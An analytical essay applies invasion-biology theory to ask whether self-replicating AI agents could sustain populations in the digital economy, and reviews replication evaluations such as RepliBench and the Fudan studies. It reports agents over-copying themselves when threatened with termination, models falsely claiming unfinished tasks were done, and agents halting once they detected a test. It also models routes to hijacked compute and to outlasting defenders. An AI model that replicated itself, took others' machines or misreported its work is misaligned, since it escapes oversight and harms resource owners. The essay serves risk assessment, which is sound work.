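# Would autonomously replicating AI agents find unexploited niches in the digital economy?

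## What would count as an unexploited niche for an AI agent?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps, using a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) to choose each step. The model itself only produces text, so to act it needs a harness, which is software that gives it tools and a memory and runs it in a loop. The harness sends the model a description of the goal and the available actions, and the model writes what to do next. The harness then carries out that action, such as running a command or opening a web page, adds the result to a record of the steps so far, and sends the record back to the model for the next step. A typical harness is OpenClaw, an open-source project that drew intense interest in early 2026. *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 study of such agents, describes it as linking a model to lasting memory, tools, a scheduler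 and messaging apps.

Autonomous replication means that an agent sets up working copies of itself and keeps them running without human help. Each copy needs a machine with a working installation, and then either enough income to pay its bills or computing power taken without paying. An unexploited niche would be a part of the digital economy where a population of such agents could keep meeting these needs, and which no business or criminal already uses fully. Whether one exists is partly a question about AI and partly one about the economy. The term "niche" comes from ecology, where researchers ask a similar question about newly arrived plants and animals.

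The concern took its present form when Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, proposed testing models for "autonomous replication and adaptation". They worked at METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities. They defined a system as having this capability to the extent that it can make money (they mention freelance work and cybercrime), buy more computing power, install itself on new systems and improve itself there, and change its approach when a strategy fails. They left out the ability to escape from a developer's control because they wanted a threshold that would still be informative if someone had leaked or stolen the model. They argued that once a model passes that threshold, one has to consider what thousands or millions of copies might do with years of running time.

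Their own agents, built on GPT-4 and an early Claude, completed only the easiest of twelve tasks. Those results are now out of date, but the idea is still in use. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute tests for self-replication as a precursor to AI systems evading human control, and past versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks listed it as a capability that requires safeguards. The institute's 2025 test set, *RepliBench*, divides self-replication into obtaining the model, getting it running on new machines, acquiring money or computing power, and keeping access to the machines while staying out of human control.

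These are all abilities of the agent. A test can show that an agent knows how to rent a server without showing how many servers it could pay for, or how much paid work it would find once ten thousand copies were looking for the same jobs.

### What gets copied

What a replicator needs depends heavily on what it copies. A weight-based replicator copies its own weights (the numbers a model learned in training) and runs the model on machines it has taken or rented. A harness replicator copies only its instructions, memory and harness, and calls a model that someone else hosts.

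The files that distinguish one agent from another are far smaller than the model an agent runs on. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a March 2026 essay by the writer eggsyntax, puts these files at about 50 kilobytes of ordinary text for an OpenClaw agent. One of them, which Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes, holds the agent's personality, values and style of communication, and the agent reads it at the start of every session. Anyone can download the rest of the harness. A model with 500 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte, which is a million times the size of the agent's text even if notes and history bring that text to a megabyte. Over a slow home connection of 10 megabits per second, the megabyte uploads in about a second and the terabyte in a little over nine days.

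A weight-based replicator first needs a model. It would have to steal the best commercial models, because laboratories guard their files, but anyone can download and run an open-weight model. It also needs hardware with enough memory and processing power to run the model at a useful speed, which rules out most ordinary computers for the larger models. The advantage of running its own model is that no provider can cut it off.

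A harness replicator can run on a cheap server or a free hosting plan, but it depends on a model provider for every step it takes. According to the essay, someone could stop it through the hosting company, the model provider or the payment channel, although it can switch to another model or provider when one refuses service. The essay's author expects harness replicators to appear sooner than escaped models and to do less harm.

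Some definitions of self-replication exclude agents that don't copy their model's weights. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts an agent as self-replicating only if it deploys a complete replica, including the model's weights, its application code and the environment in which they run. That standard is sensible if the worry is a model that nobody can switch off. But agents that don't copy the weights need the fewest resources, so this search for niches includes both kinds.

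### Taking computing power or buying it

An agent that buys its computing power has to run something like a business. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write its condition for paying its own way as

expected revenue ≥ model use + outside tools + servers and storage + transaction fees + failed attempts

with everything measured over the same period. The last item is easy to overlook. An agent that botches half its jobs still pays for the model's output on all of them. It also needs a way to hold money and suppliers who will accept it, which is why Qu and colleagues expect such agents to rely on cryptocurrency, where control of funds depends on possession of a key and does not require a verified human identity.

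An agent that uses computing power without permission doesn't have to pay for it, but it needs poorly protected machines or accounts whose owners don't notice. Harness replicators can also do this. *Personality Self-Replicators* gives a deliberately harmless example in which an owner tells her agent to copy itself, and it rents a server with her account while she sleeps. If she hadn't told it to copy itself and never looked at the bill, the copy would be running on computing power taken without her permission.

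| | Takes its computing power | Buys its computing power |
|---|---|---|
| **Weight-based replicator** | Needs hijacked machines strong enough to run the model, and owners who overlook the load | Needs income that covers the rent of strong machines, and a supplier that accepts its payment |
| **Harness replicator** | Needs someone else's server and model account, and an owner who overlooks the charges | Needs income that covers a small server and the provider's fees, and a provider that does not block it |

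An agent can buy computing power and still break the law. It could rent servers with the proceeds of fraud, or run its harness on a hijacked machine while paying legitimately for access to the model.

### The growth balance

The standard definition of a niche comes from the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson's *Concluding Remarks* (1957), which tre each condition that matters to a species, such as temperature, as one axis of a many-dimensional space. The niche is the region of that space in which the species could persist indefinitely. For an AI agent, the axes would include the price of model output, the pay for the work it can do, the number of machines it can reach and how fast defenders act.

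Persistence comes down to births and deaths. *Can They Make It on Their Own?*, a paper on hosts and their microbes, restates Hutchinson's definition in terms of the net reproductive rate, r. Inside the niche r is above zero and the population grows, outside it r is below zero and the population eventually dies out, and the boundary runs where r equals zero. Hutchinson himself moved in this direction. Holt, in *Reflections on an essential but elusive ecological metaphor*, contrasts the 1957 definition with a version from 1978 that treats the niche as a surface of growth rates across environments. For agents the balance is

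net growth = copies made per day − copies lost per day

with both terms counted per existing copy. Qu and colleagues arrive at much the same condition when they say that a lineage of agents persists if it starts new copies faster than others take them down. Takedowns are only part of the losses, however. Reboots, software patches, rival intruders and unpaid bills also remove copies, and the removal rate used here, the share of copies lost per day, covers them all.

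Suppose an agent costs $20 a day to run and earns $26, and a new copy costs $60 to set up. The surplus of $6 a day pays for one new copy every ten days, so the population grows by 10% a day before removals. If copies last eight days on average, 12.5% are removed each day and the population shrinks by 2.5% a day. Of 100 copies, about ten remain after three months. If copies last twelve days, removals fall to 8.3% a day, the population grows by about 1.7% a day, and 100 copies become about 450 in three months.

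The agent makes the same daily profit in both cases. Whether a population of these agents could survive therefore depends on how long the copies last, as well as on whether an agent can earn more than it spends and can copy itself.

The result is also sensitive to income. If earnings fall from $26 to $23 a day, the surplus halves and each copy takes twenty days to pay for, so a population whose copies last twelve days on average dies out. Growth itself can lower earnings, because every new copy competes with the others for the same work. A copy that lasts twelve days must earn a surplus of $5 a day to replace itself, so the niche is full and growth stops once competition has pushed earnings down by $1 a day, to $25.

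These figures also assume that the copies pool their money. If each copy has to save its own $60, and loses its savings when someone removes it, many are removed before they reproduce. Assuming the same chance of removal every day, the average life needed to break even rises from ten days to a little over fourteen, so a population whose copies last twelve days on average dies out. Qu and colleagues describe both shared and independent wallets. The developer who controls a shared wallet can stop the whole population by withdrawing the funds.

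The same balance applies to agents that capture machines instead of paying for them, but it involves much less money. The number of copies made per day then depends on how many new machines each existing copy can capture and put to use.

### When a population has established itself

A population can grow for a while without having a niche, which is why ecologists separate arrival from establishment. *The spread of non‐native species* describes a species as established once it has survived, reproduced and formed a self-sustaining population in its new surroundings. Many species never reach that stage. A population of agents would be established if it could sustain itself without anyone launching more copies or adding funds.

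*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) describes a simulation that shows early growth can be misleading. Its agents are simple rule-following programs without a language model. Each one runs on a rented server, shares media files and holds a Bitcoin wallet. Every twelve hours it checks its finances and, depending on the result, renews its lease, sets up a child server, gives its remaining money to a richer peer before expiring, or does nothing. In one run, the founding server started with €10,000 and had no income. It produced 33 descendants within 25 simulated days, and the population stayed near that level until day 48. By day 153 every server was gone. On day 40 the population would have looked like a successful replicator because it was still spending the original €10,000.

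In another run the servers received income, and the population lasted the full 510 days, with 268 births and 190 deaths. Dogariu and Pouwelse set the payments at ten times each server's rent, partly because their simulated Bitcoin network lost about half of all transfers, and they say file sharing would realistically earn much less. The run shows that the copying mechanism works when money is plentiful, but it doesn't test whether customers would supply that money.

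*From trickle to flood*, a study of tropical fruit flies in California, also concludes that observers can rarely tell when a small population becomes self-sustaining, because chance affects small populations so strongly and observers miss some individuals. The same problems would apply to a few dozen AI agents scattered across rented and hijacked servers. If a handful of copies survived for a month, that would be only weak evidence of a niche. Failing to find any copies would also do little to show that no niche exists.

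### Empty niches and badly used ones

Ecologists have disagreed over whether an "empty niche" makes sense. The answer depends on the definition of a niche, which has changed over time, as *The species chromatogram* recounts. Joseph Grinnell defined a niche in 1917 as a place in an environment, and Charles Elton defined it in 1927 as a role in the food chain, either of which can be vacant. Hutchinson later defined it as a property of a species, so on a strict reading a niche can't exist without a species.

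An unexploited niche for a particular agent is a set of resources and conditions that would let a population of that agent at least replace its losses and that no existing population, criminal or legal, fully uses. Idle resources alone are not enough. A million unguarded computers are not a niche for a weight-based replicator if none of them can run its model, and they may be a poor one even for a lighter agent if their owners wipe them every few days.

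The definition covers two situations. A niche may be empty, as it would be if some online tasks paid too little to be worth a person's time but enough to cover an agent's costs. A niche may also be occupied but poorly used. For example, a criminal who mines cryptocurrency on a hijacked server may be using it poorly if the same processor could earn more by running an agent.

An occupied niche is harder for an agent to exploit than an empty one. In an empty niche, the agent has to outpace defenders and ordinary breakdowns. In an occupied one, it also faces incumbents, who can throw it off the machine, undercut its prices, and often copy its advantage. A botnet's owner, for example, can download an open-weight model as easily as a newcomer can. Hutchinson allowed for this competition by distinguishing the fundamental niche, where a species could live if left alone, from the realised niche, which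 remains once other species have had their effect. An agent that would earn $26 a day by itself might earn $22 among rivals, and at $22 it needs thirty days to pay for a copy.

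## What does invasion biology say about when newcomers establish themselves?

Invasion biologists have spent decades studying why some plants and animals that people bring to a new place build self-sustaining populations while others die out. Their theory offers a way to judge whether AI agents would find room in an economy that businesses and criminals already occupy.

One of the field's best-known hypotheses comes from Charles Elton, who argued in *The Ecology of Invasions by Animals and Plants* (1958) that communities with few species are easier to upset than richer ones and "more vulnerable to invasions". His examples were oceanic islands and fields planted with a single crop. The usual explanation is that more species use more of the available resources and leave less for a newcomer (Levine and D'Antonio, *Elton Revisited*, 1999). A richer community is also more likely to contain something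 that eats the newcomer. Ecologists use the term "biotic resistance" for the amount by which resident species reduce a newcomer's success.

Elton didn't clearly separate how easily a newcomer settles from how much damage it does. Islands often suffer badly from invaders, but reviews that Levine and D'Antonio cite found too little data to say whether intact island communities are easier to enter. The same distinction applies to AI agents. A large population could live on idle computers and do little damage, while serious harm could come from a dozen copies that never establish a population.

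Mathematical models generally support Elton. Several of the models that Levine and D'Antonio reviewed set the strength of competition between each pair of species at random, discard the unstable communities, and add one new species to each of the others. Newcomers succeed less often in communities with more species. Ted Case found that even newcomers that competed as well as the residents often failed in these communities, because they arrived in small numbers and the species that starts out more abundant tends to win. In simulations by Richard Law and Daniel Morton, communities ended up with about five species regardless of how many candidate species they were assembled from, but those assembled from a larger pool resisted newcomers better. Law and Morton explained that more kinds of newcomer had already tried to enter them. The internet may resemble the communities from larger pools, since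 criminals have spent decades trying ways to make money from other people's computers.

The newcomers in these models resemble the residents, which is an important limitation here. Levine and D'Antonio expected diversity to offer little protection against a newcomer that competes better than every resident or lives on a resource that none of them uses. An AI agent that can read, write and plan might be such a newcomer.

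### How much the residents leave

Shea and Chesson proposed a broader concept, "niche opportunity", in *Community ecology theory as a framework for biological invasions* (2002). A niche opportunity is the set of conditions that favour an invasion, which depend on the resources, natural enemies and physical environment a newcomer meets, and on how these interact and vary in time and space. Opportunities differ between communities, and a disruption can greatly increase them, especially if the resident species cope badly with the new conditions.

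David Tilman's theory of resource competition, from around 1980, makes the part about resources exact. It starts from the same balance of births and deaths as any population model, but lets births depend on how much of a resource is free:

growth per head = rR/(K + R) − m

Here R is the free amount of the resource and m is the share of the population lost per day. The maximum birth rate, which the population approaches when the resource is plentiful, is r. K is the free amount at which births reach half that maximum. The population neither grows nor shrinks when births equal losses:

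rR/(K + R) = m

rR = mK + mR

R* = mK/(r − m)

R* is the break-even level, the amount of free resource at which a population neither grows nor shrinks. A resident population grows, using up more of the resource, until it has drawn the free amount down to its own R*. A newcomer that arrives afterwards has only that amount available, so it can grow only if its own R* is lower.

Suppose the resource is idle machines, counted per thousand machines on a network. A resident botnet has r = 1, K = 10 and m = 0.2, which gives R* = 2/0.8 = 2.5, so it leaves 2.5 machines per thousand free. An otherwise identical newcomer loses copies twice as fast, with m = 0.4, so it needs 4/0.6, or about 6.7, free machines per thousand. With only 2.5 free, it makes 0.2 new copies per existing copy per day and loses 0.4, so it dies out. It would have survived on the same network without the resident.

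R* does not depend on the supply of machines. If the number of vulnerable machines on the network doubles, the resident population grows until 2.5 per thousand are free again, and the newcomer still fails. A count of vulnerable machines is therefore a poor guide to how much room a newcomer would have, unless something keeps the residents from expanding.

To get in, the newcomer in this example would have to either cut its losses below 0.2, more than double its maximum birth rate, or get by with far fewer free machines (a K below 3.75 instead of 10). The higher its losses already are, the more a further increase raises the break-even level. With r = 1 and K = 10, that level is 15 when m is 0.6, 40 when it is 0.8 and 90 when it is 0.9. Once m reaches 1, no number of free machines is enough. The level rises this steeply because copying takes time, however many machines are available. *Species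 pool distributions along functional trade-offs shape plant productivity–diversity relationships* (2017) uses a simpler version of the rule, in which births rise in proportion to the resource without limit. The break-even level is then m/f, where f is the growth that each free unit allows, so a newcomer with twice the losses needs exactly twice as much of the resource.

About 75% of the tests in one meta-analysis supported the theory's predictions, and 23 of 25 studies of phytoplankton (drifting algae) supported it strongly, according to *Ecology and evolution of competitive trait variation in natural phytoplankton communities* (2022). Much less is known about how well it predicts the winner in natural communities where conditions vary. Chance can also make the prediction wrong. In the simulations of *Predicting the outcome of competition when fitness inequality is variable* (2015), the better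 competitor won most reliably when its advantage was large, both populations started large and both grew fast. Otherwise the weaker one sometimes won, or both died out.

### Several resources, and conditions that change

When a single resource limits every population, the population that can break even at the lowest level of that resource eventually drives out the others, as *A microbiologist's field guide to community ecology* (2026) explains. The result is different when populations need several resources.

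Suppose two resident populations both need processor time and network bandwidth. One needs 2 free units of processor time and 6 of bandwidth to maintain its numbers, and the other needs 6 of processor time and 2 of bandwidth. If they coexist in a steady state, 6 units of each resource stay free, because each population stops growing when the resource it needs most falls to 6. A newcomer that needs 5 units of each can then grow, even though one resident needs only 2 units of processor time and the other only 2 of bandwidth. An agent therefore doesn't have to beat the best specialist at everything, and it may be enough to combine abilities that the specialists don't combine.

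Fluctuating conditions also let newcomers establish themselves, but mainly those that grow fast. A newcomer with r = 2, K = 20 and m = 0.4 has a break-even level of 5, so a resident that leaves 2.5 units free keeps it out under steady conditions. But if the free amount occasionally jumps to 30, for example when someone discloses a flaw in widely used software, the newcomer grows at a rate of 0.8 per day during the glut, while the earlier resident grows at 0.55. When only 2.5 units are free, the newcomer shrinks at a rate of about 0.18 per day, so it survives if gluts fill more than about 18% of the time. The earlier newcomer that differs from the resident only in having m = 0.4 does not benefit from these fluctuations, because the resident outgrows it at every level of the resource.

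*Phytoplankton Succession in Recurrently Fluctuating Environments* (2015) describes a similar pattern in algae. When nutrient supplies keep shifting, each species is the best competitor for a time, so many more species can coexist than under a constant supply.

### The dispute over vacant niches

The break-even rule also helps answer whether a niche can be vacant. Ecologists disagreed about the evidence for vacant niches as well as about definitions. In the early 1980s, John Lawton compared the insects that feed on bracken in northern England and New Mexico. New Mexico's bracken had far fewer kinds of insect, and English insects fed on the plant in some ways that no insect in New Mexico did. Lawton concluded that these unused ways of feeding were vacant niches.

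Bruce Herbold and Peter Moyle objected to the idea of a vacant niche in *Introduced Species and Vacant Niches* (1986). They argued that vacant niches can't be sensibly counted, because one can imagine endless ways of living that no species follows. They also thought the term misled wildlife managers by suggesting that an introduced species will fill an empty niche without harming the species already there.

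Both sides have a point, and most of the disagreement disappears once someone specifies the newcomer. One can then compare how much of a resource is free with how much that newcomer needs, given the losses it would suffer there. Insects may leave part of the bracken plant uneaten because, for example, predators catch anything that feeds there. Similarly, criminals may leave a certain kind of machine unused because nobody has thought of using it, because it earns too little, or because its owners watch it closely.

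Herbold and Moyle's worry about side effects also applies here. A newcomer that enters by drawing a resource below the residents' break-even level will reduce their numbers or replace them, so a successful invasion doesn't show that the niche was empty.

### Enemies left behind

Losses depend partly on enemies, and a newcomer may have fewer of them than the residents do. The enemy release hypothesis, as Colautti and colleagues (2004) state it, links the abundance or impact of some introduced species to a scarcity of natural enemies in the new range compared with the native one. In the break-even rule, release lowers m and therefore R*. Their review found that introduced populations tended to have fewer kinds of enemy than populations in the native range. But the introduced populations didn't consistently suffer less from enemies than the native species living next to them, as they would need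 to for release to give them an advantage.

An exotic plant's success depends partly on whether the animals that eat it are native or exotic. *Opposing Effects of Native and Exotic Herbivores on Plant Invasions* (Parker, Burkepile and Hay, 2006) pooled 63 field experiments with more than 100 exotic plant species. Native plant-eaters suppressed the exotic plants, whereas exotic plant-eaters increased their abundance and the number of their species. An exotic plant leaves its specialist enemies behind but meets new animals with a broad diet. Parker and colleagues concluded that plants are especially vulnerable to such unfamiliar animals because the plants have not evolved defences against them.

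A new kind of AI agent would be in a similar position. It might escape tools that recognise known malicious programs. This would resemble "defensive innovation", which *Enemy escape* (2017) lists as one of several ways a population can escape its enemies' control. The agent would still face measures that don't depend on recognising it, such as software updates, spending limits and administrators who wipe any machine that behaves oddly.

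### How many arrive together

Propagule pressure is the number of individuals that arrive and the number of times they arrive. Repeated arrivals can make establishment likely even when each one will probably fail. If each launch of an agent has an independent 1% chance of founding a lasting population, 100 launches have a 63% chance of at least one success, and 500 have a 99% chance.

Repeated arrivals can also make it look as if a niche exists when it doesn't. If someone launches ten copies a day into a market where the population shrinks by 20% a day, the population will level off at about fifty copies, and all of them will disappear soon after the launches stop. Levine and D'Antonio describe a related problem in field surveys. Along rivers, the places that receive the most seeds can have both more native species and more exotic ones, so the number of exotics may reflect only the seed supply.

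The number of newcomers that arrive together matters because a small population can fail where a larger one would succeed. This is called the Allee effect, after the ecologist Warder Clyde Allee, who found with Edith Bowen in 1932 that goldfish in water containing toxic colloidal silver survived longer in a group than alone. A strong Allee effect creates a threshold below which a population declines and above which it grows.

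Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, applied this idea to agents that gain computing power by breaking into other people's systems. If the agents work separately, a population of any size grows when each agent's chance of success is high enough and shrinks when it isn't. If they work together and share what they discover, their chance of success rises with their number N:

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

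Here τ is the time that one joint attempt takes, p(N) is the chance that it succeeds, κ is the number of agents added per existing agent after a success, and μ is the share lost during an attempt. The population grows when p(N) exceeds μ/κ. Crawley and Tanaka model the work of gaining access as a search through many possible paths, which the agents divide among themselves. From this they derive a rule by which each doubling of the population reduces the chance of failure by the same proportion. The threshold is then

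N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

where p_ref is the success rate at a tested population size N_ref, and β measures how much the agents gain from working together.

In the paper's example, 16 agents succeed in 10% of attempts but would need to succeed in 20% to sustain their population. With β at 0.035, each doubling of the population lowers the chance of failure by only 2.4%, but a population of more than about 463 agents can still grow. A laboratory that tested 16 agents and saw their numbers decline could therefore wrongly conclude that the model was safe to deploy in large numbers.

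The result depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. By the same formula, the threshold falls to 86 agents if β is 0.07 and rises to about 5,800 if β is 0.02. The threshold is just as sensitive to losses. If a 20% success rate is enough when 10% of agents disappear per attempt, then losses of 12% raise the threshold to about 2,000 and losses of 15% raise it to about 21,000. Crawley and Tanaka cite a study by Zhan and colleagues in which success on software tasks rose with the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024, but those agents were not trying to acquire computing power. OpenAI has published results on cybersecurity tasks only for groups of up to 16 agents, although it has run about 10,000 at once on a mathematical problem.

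Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy theory. It assumes that machines and credentials never run short and that the share of agents lost stays the same as the population grows. Shortages and rising losses are two of the main things that could keep such a population small, and Crawley and Tanaka suggest replacing the constants with functions of population size where the assumptions fail. Their threshold is therefore best read as a condition for starting to grow. Whether growth could continue depends on what resources the residents leave and how defenders respond.

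### Do residents keep newcomers out?

Field evidence suggests that residents usually hold back a weaker competitor but don't exclude it completely, as they would in the simplest version of Tilman's theory. Levine, Adler and Yelenik (2004), in *Meta-analysis of biotic resistance to exotic plant invasions*, combined results from experiments on the effects of resident competitors, plant-eating animals, soil fungi and community diversity. All of these except soil fungi greatly reduced the establishment and performance of individual invaders. But they found little evidence that residents repelled invasions altogether, and concluded that residents mostly limit how abundant an invader becomes after it establishes itself.

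*Dynamics of biotic resistance to plant invasions* (Sheppard, Brian and colleagues, 2026) combines the results of 240 experiments published between 1987 and 2023. Across 1,468 observations, resistance lowered the newcomers' performance by 0.77 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 0.86), so a typical newcomer facing resistance did worse than roughly 78% of those that didn't face it. Competition had the strongest effect, followed by enemies above ground such as grazing animals. In every competition experiment, the native plants were in place before the newcomer. Where experiments combined two kinds of resistance, the total effect was usually the sum of the separate effects.

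This is good evidence that residents affect newcomers, but weaker evidence about whether newcomers establish themselves. Only eight of the 240 studies measured population growth, and most recorded how large the plants grew or how many survived. A stunted plant can still leave enough seeds to replace itself. Results also varied so much between studies that the average is a poor guide to any particular invasion. In the 62 studies that also included native newcomers, Sheppard and colleagues detected no difference in how strongly residents resisted native and foreign plants, so being foreign in itself neither helped nor hurt.

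Established plants suppress newcomers in the field rather than excluding them as theory predicts, partly because plants compete for several resources in changing weather and partly because newcomers differ from the residents. In grassland experiments, established plants most strongly inhibited newcomers of their own functional type. An AI agent that sends spam or mines cryptocurrency would therefore meet more resistance than one that found a different use for the same machines.

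Diversity alone is a poor guide to whether a newcomer will establish itself. Jason Fridley and colleagues described an "invasion paradox" in 2007: experiments on small plots often show that communities with more species resist invaders better, whereas surveys of large areas usually find more exotic species where there are more native ones. This is probably because fertile and varied places suit natives and exotics alike, which hides the effect of competition between neighbours. A busy part of the digital economy could likewise attract many kinds of criminal because it is rich in resources, and still have room for another.

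Ecologists have also looked for a general success rate. In 1996, Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter proposed the tens rule: about 10% of imported species escape into the wild, about 10% of those establish themselves, and about 10% of those become pests. By "10%" they meant anything from 5% to 20%. If the rule held, about one imported species in a hundred would establish itself and one in a thousand would become a pest.

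The tens rule hasn't held up well. In 2005, Jonathan Jeschke and David Strayer tested it on freshwater fish, birds and mammals introduced between Europe and North America. About half of the introduced species established themselves, and about half of those spread. Jeschke and Petr Pyšek later suggested replacing the rule with success rates of about 50% for vertebrates and 25% for other organisms. Records of failed introductions are often missing, so these rates may be too high. But people also release game birds and fish on purpose, several at a time and in places that suit them, and many launches of AI agents might be deliberate too. The tens rule therefore gives little reason to assume that 90% of agents would fail. The US National Academies noted that the newcomer's numbers, the community and the environment are all crucial to an invasion, but that too little is known about how they interact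 to predict its course.

### From species to software

Several authors have applied these ideas to AI. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks compared dangerous AI agents to an invasive species. He argued that AI populations will meet the conditions for natural selection, which are that individuals vary, pass on their traits and differ in how successfully they reproduce. That may be right, but natural selection also operates in a population that is dying out, so his argument doesn't show that agents would find enough resources to persist. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) proposed using ecological theory to assess the risk from AI applications, and derived three risk indicators from population and ecosystem models.

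Parts of the theory fit software well. A population of agents, like a population of plants, has to replace its losses, and two intruders can't both use all of one processor. Most of the models behind Elton's hypothesis also assume that populations are thoroughly mixed, so that every species meets every other. Levine and D'Antonio point out that in nature this is realistic only among close neighbours. The assumption suits the internet better, because a program can reach exposed machines on another continent within seconds, which leaves a weak competitor few distant refuges. Fast dispersal also means that the number of arrivals is unlikely to limit agents, and that scattered copies can easily find one another and cooperate.

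Resources that agents buy fit this model less well, because a cloud provider that sees more demand can add servers, and a few thousand new customers barely affect its prices. An agent that has to earn the money it spends competes for paid work, so R is the amount of suitable work that nobody else has taken.

The comparison weakens further because software can be redesigned on purpose. A plant's r, K and m change over generations, but an agent could switch to a cheaper model overnight, or rewrite the instructions that got its last hundred copies caught, so a break-even level measured today may be wrong next month. Its competitors can do the same. Sheppard and colleagues found signs that resistance to an alien plant weakens at first and strengthens again after roughly 200 years, which they attribute to native communities adapting. Criminals could copy a successful agent's methods within days,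 so any advantage from being new would be short-lived.

Copies of a program are also much more alike than members of a species, so one software update or one decision by a model provider could remove most of a population at once. A population that grows by 2% a day needs almost four months to recover from losing 90% of its copies. If it suffered such a loss four times a year, it would shrink in the long run even though it grew nearly every day.

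The largest difference from biological invasions is that digital resources have owners who can withdraw them. A company can close accounts, change passwords or disconnect servers when it notices unusual use, so the share of copies lost each day would rise as the population grew. In the earlier network, where r = 1 and K = 10, each copy makes about 0.29 new ones a day if 4 machines per thousand stay free. If a small population loses 20% of its copies a day but a conspicuous one loses 40%, the population will grow until its daily losses reach 29% and then stop, even if it never runs short of machines. Such a niche would be real but small, and its size would depend on how many copies the owners overlook. If the owners respond late and all at once, the agents may instead grow rapidly and then die out. Case's models produced a similar outcome among species, in which a newcomer spread at first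 but changed its surroundings so much that it went extinct.

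## Can AI agents copy themselves and keep running today?

Since late 2024, several research groups have tested whether AI agents can copy themselves. Agents now do this fairly often on machines researchers have prepared, including machines they must first break into. There is much less evidence on how long the copies would last. Most experiments ended soon after a copy began working, and none tested the agents against human defenders.

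### Copying onto a machine the agent may use

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported the first complete successes at self-replication (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*). They put two open-weight models in a harness with command-line access and told them to replicate themselves on the same device. A trial succeeded if the agent, without help, started a second system with the same abilities that kept running independently of the first. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in nine of ten trials and Meta's Llama 3.1-70B in five of ten. With so few trials, the true rates could be from about 60% to 98% for Qwen and from about 24% to 76% for Llama. In one failed trial, the agent shut down its own model while trying to clear a conflict between programs.

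The group's next study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), tested 32 models in ten trials each. The researchers asked each agent to copy itself into a separate container, a walled-off environment that behaves much like another computer. The agent had to log in to a service that allocated the container, transfer its files, install and start the model, and then start the harness. The researchers deliberately left some necessary software off the list of requirements, so the agent also had to work out what was missing. Eleven models succeeded at least once. The two best succeeded in 70% of trials, and a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in 30%.

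These results seemed to contradict findings from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose stronger models had completed few of the important steps in related tasks. Pan and colleagues argue that the companies' harnesses underused the models' abilities, and that outsiders can't check this because the companies published few details. The researchers' own harness made the model plan three steps ahead and list what it still lacked.

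But the Fudan task was also easier in some ways. The instruction gave the agent the address of the allocation service and its passkey, and the container came with a suitable graphics processor (GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models). Most of the remaining work was copying files, installing software and reading error messages, which language models do well. The agents didn't have to earn money or buy computing power, as METR's definition of autonomous replication requires. Pan and colleagues reply that copying files is only part of the task, since the copy must also run and be able to replicate again. That is fair, and their experiments show that installation is no longer much of a barrier for a weight-based replicator that already has a good machine, but they don't show that it could get such a machine itself.

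### The steps before and after copying

RepliBench, the test set from the UK's AI Security Institute, tests agents on more of what the Fudan researchers supplied. Its 86 tasks form 20 families, which include signing up for a cloud account, moving a model's weights past security measures of varying strength, and setting up copies across a network so that those copies can do the same. Most outside services, such as payment processors and cloud providers, are simulated.

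Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original 2025 results, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on nine of the 20 in their hardest versions. The score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so if the attempts are independent, an agent needs only about a 7% chance per attempt to reach 50%. Ten attempts are reasonable for installing software, but an agent that fails to pass an identity check or steal guarded files may not get a second try.

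The models did best at obtaining computing power. They could find their way around cloud providers' websites, rent servers of the right size and handle cryptocurrency payments. Their results on the other parts of the problem were weaker:

| Part of replication | What the models could do | Where they failed |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining money and computing power | Rent servers, and sometimes persuade simulated people to send money | Every test of a customer identity check |
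| Obtaining the model's weights | Copy them out under simple security | More realistic defences |
| Copying onto new machines | Write programs that spread themselves | Building reliable deployments from scratch |
| Keeping access | Some of the component tasks | Setting up agents that keep running for long periods |

The AI Security Institute treats the tests as a way to rule out replication. A model that fails a necessary step probably can't replicate on its own, but passing every step separately doesn't show that it can combine them. The scores may understate what the models could do, because some models reported finishing tasks they had not begun, and others refused to continue after detecting that they were in a simulation.

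These were models from early 2025, and the institute expected better identity-check results because image generators had already improved. Measured self-replication ability rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to later institute figures cited in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*.

### Copying without an instruction to copy

An agent that can copy itself may never try to. Whether agents try on their own affects how many replicators might arise by accident, but it matters less if a criminal or an enthusiast launches an agent for that purpose.

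Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, gave 21 models tasks that an agent could solve by copying itself, though nobody had mentioned that option. The agents ran as services on a cluster managed by Kubernetes, software that starts and stops programs across many machines. In one scenario, an agent had to bring its workload back to a healthy level as requests piled up. In the other, it had to keep its service available while an automated process kept shutting down copies. Each model had ten trials per scenario, and the researchers counted how often it made more copies than the task needed.

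Under heavy load, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both copied themselves in every trial. Qwen made 66 copies in total and always made more than necessary, while Claude made 20 and never exceeded the number needed. When threatened with termination, however, Claude made too many copies in nine of ten trials. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half of the agents had a strong tendency towards uncontrolled replication.

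That conclusion is too strong. Adding copies is the normal way to fix an overloaded service, and in the first scenario an agent could do it with a single command. Kubernetes then created the copies. The closed models also ran on their providers' servers, so their "copies" didn't include their weights. The results for the termination scenario are hard to interpret, because Zhang and colleagues report that some models launched copies in up to 80% of trials but give those models' total number of copies as zero. Their main defence is that they measured excess copying separately from successful copying, and this does distinguish models that stop when the job is done from models that don't.

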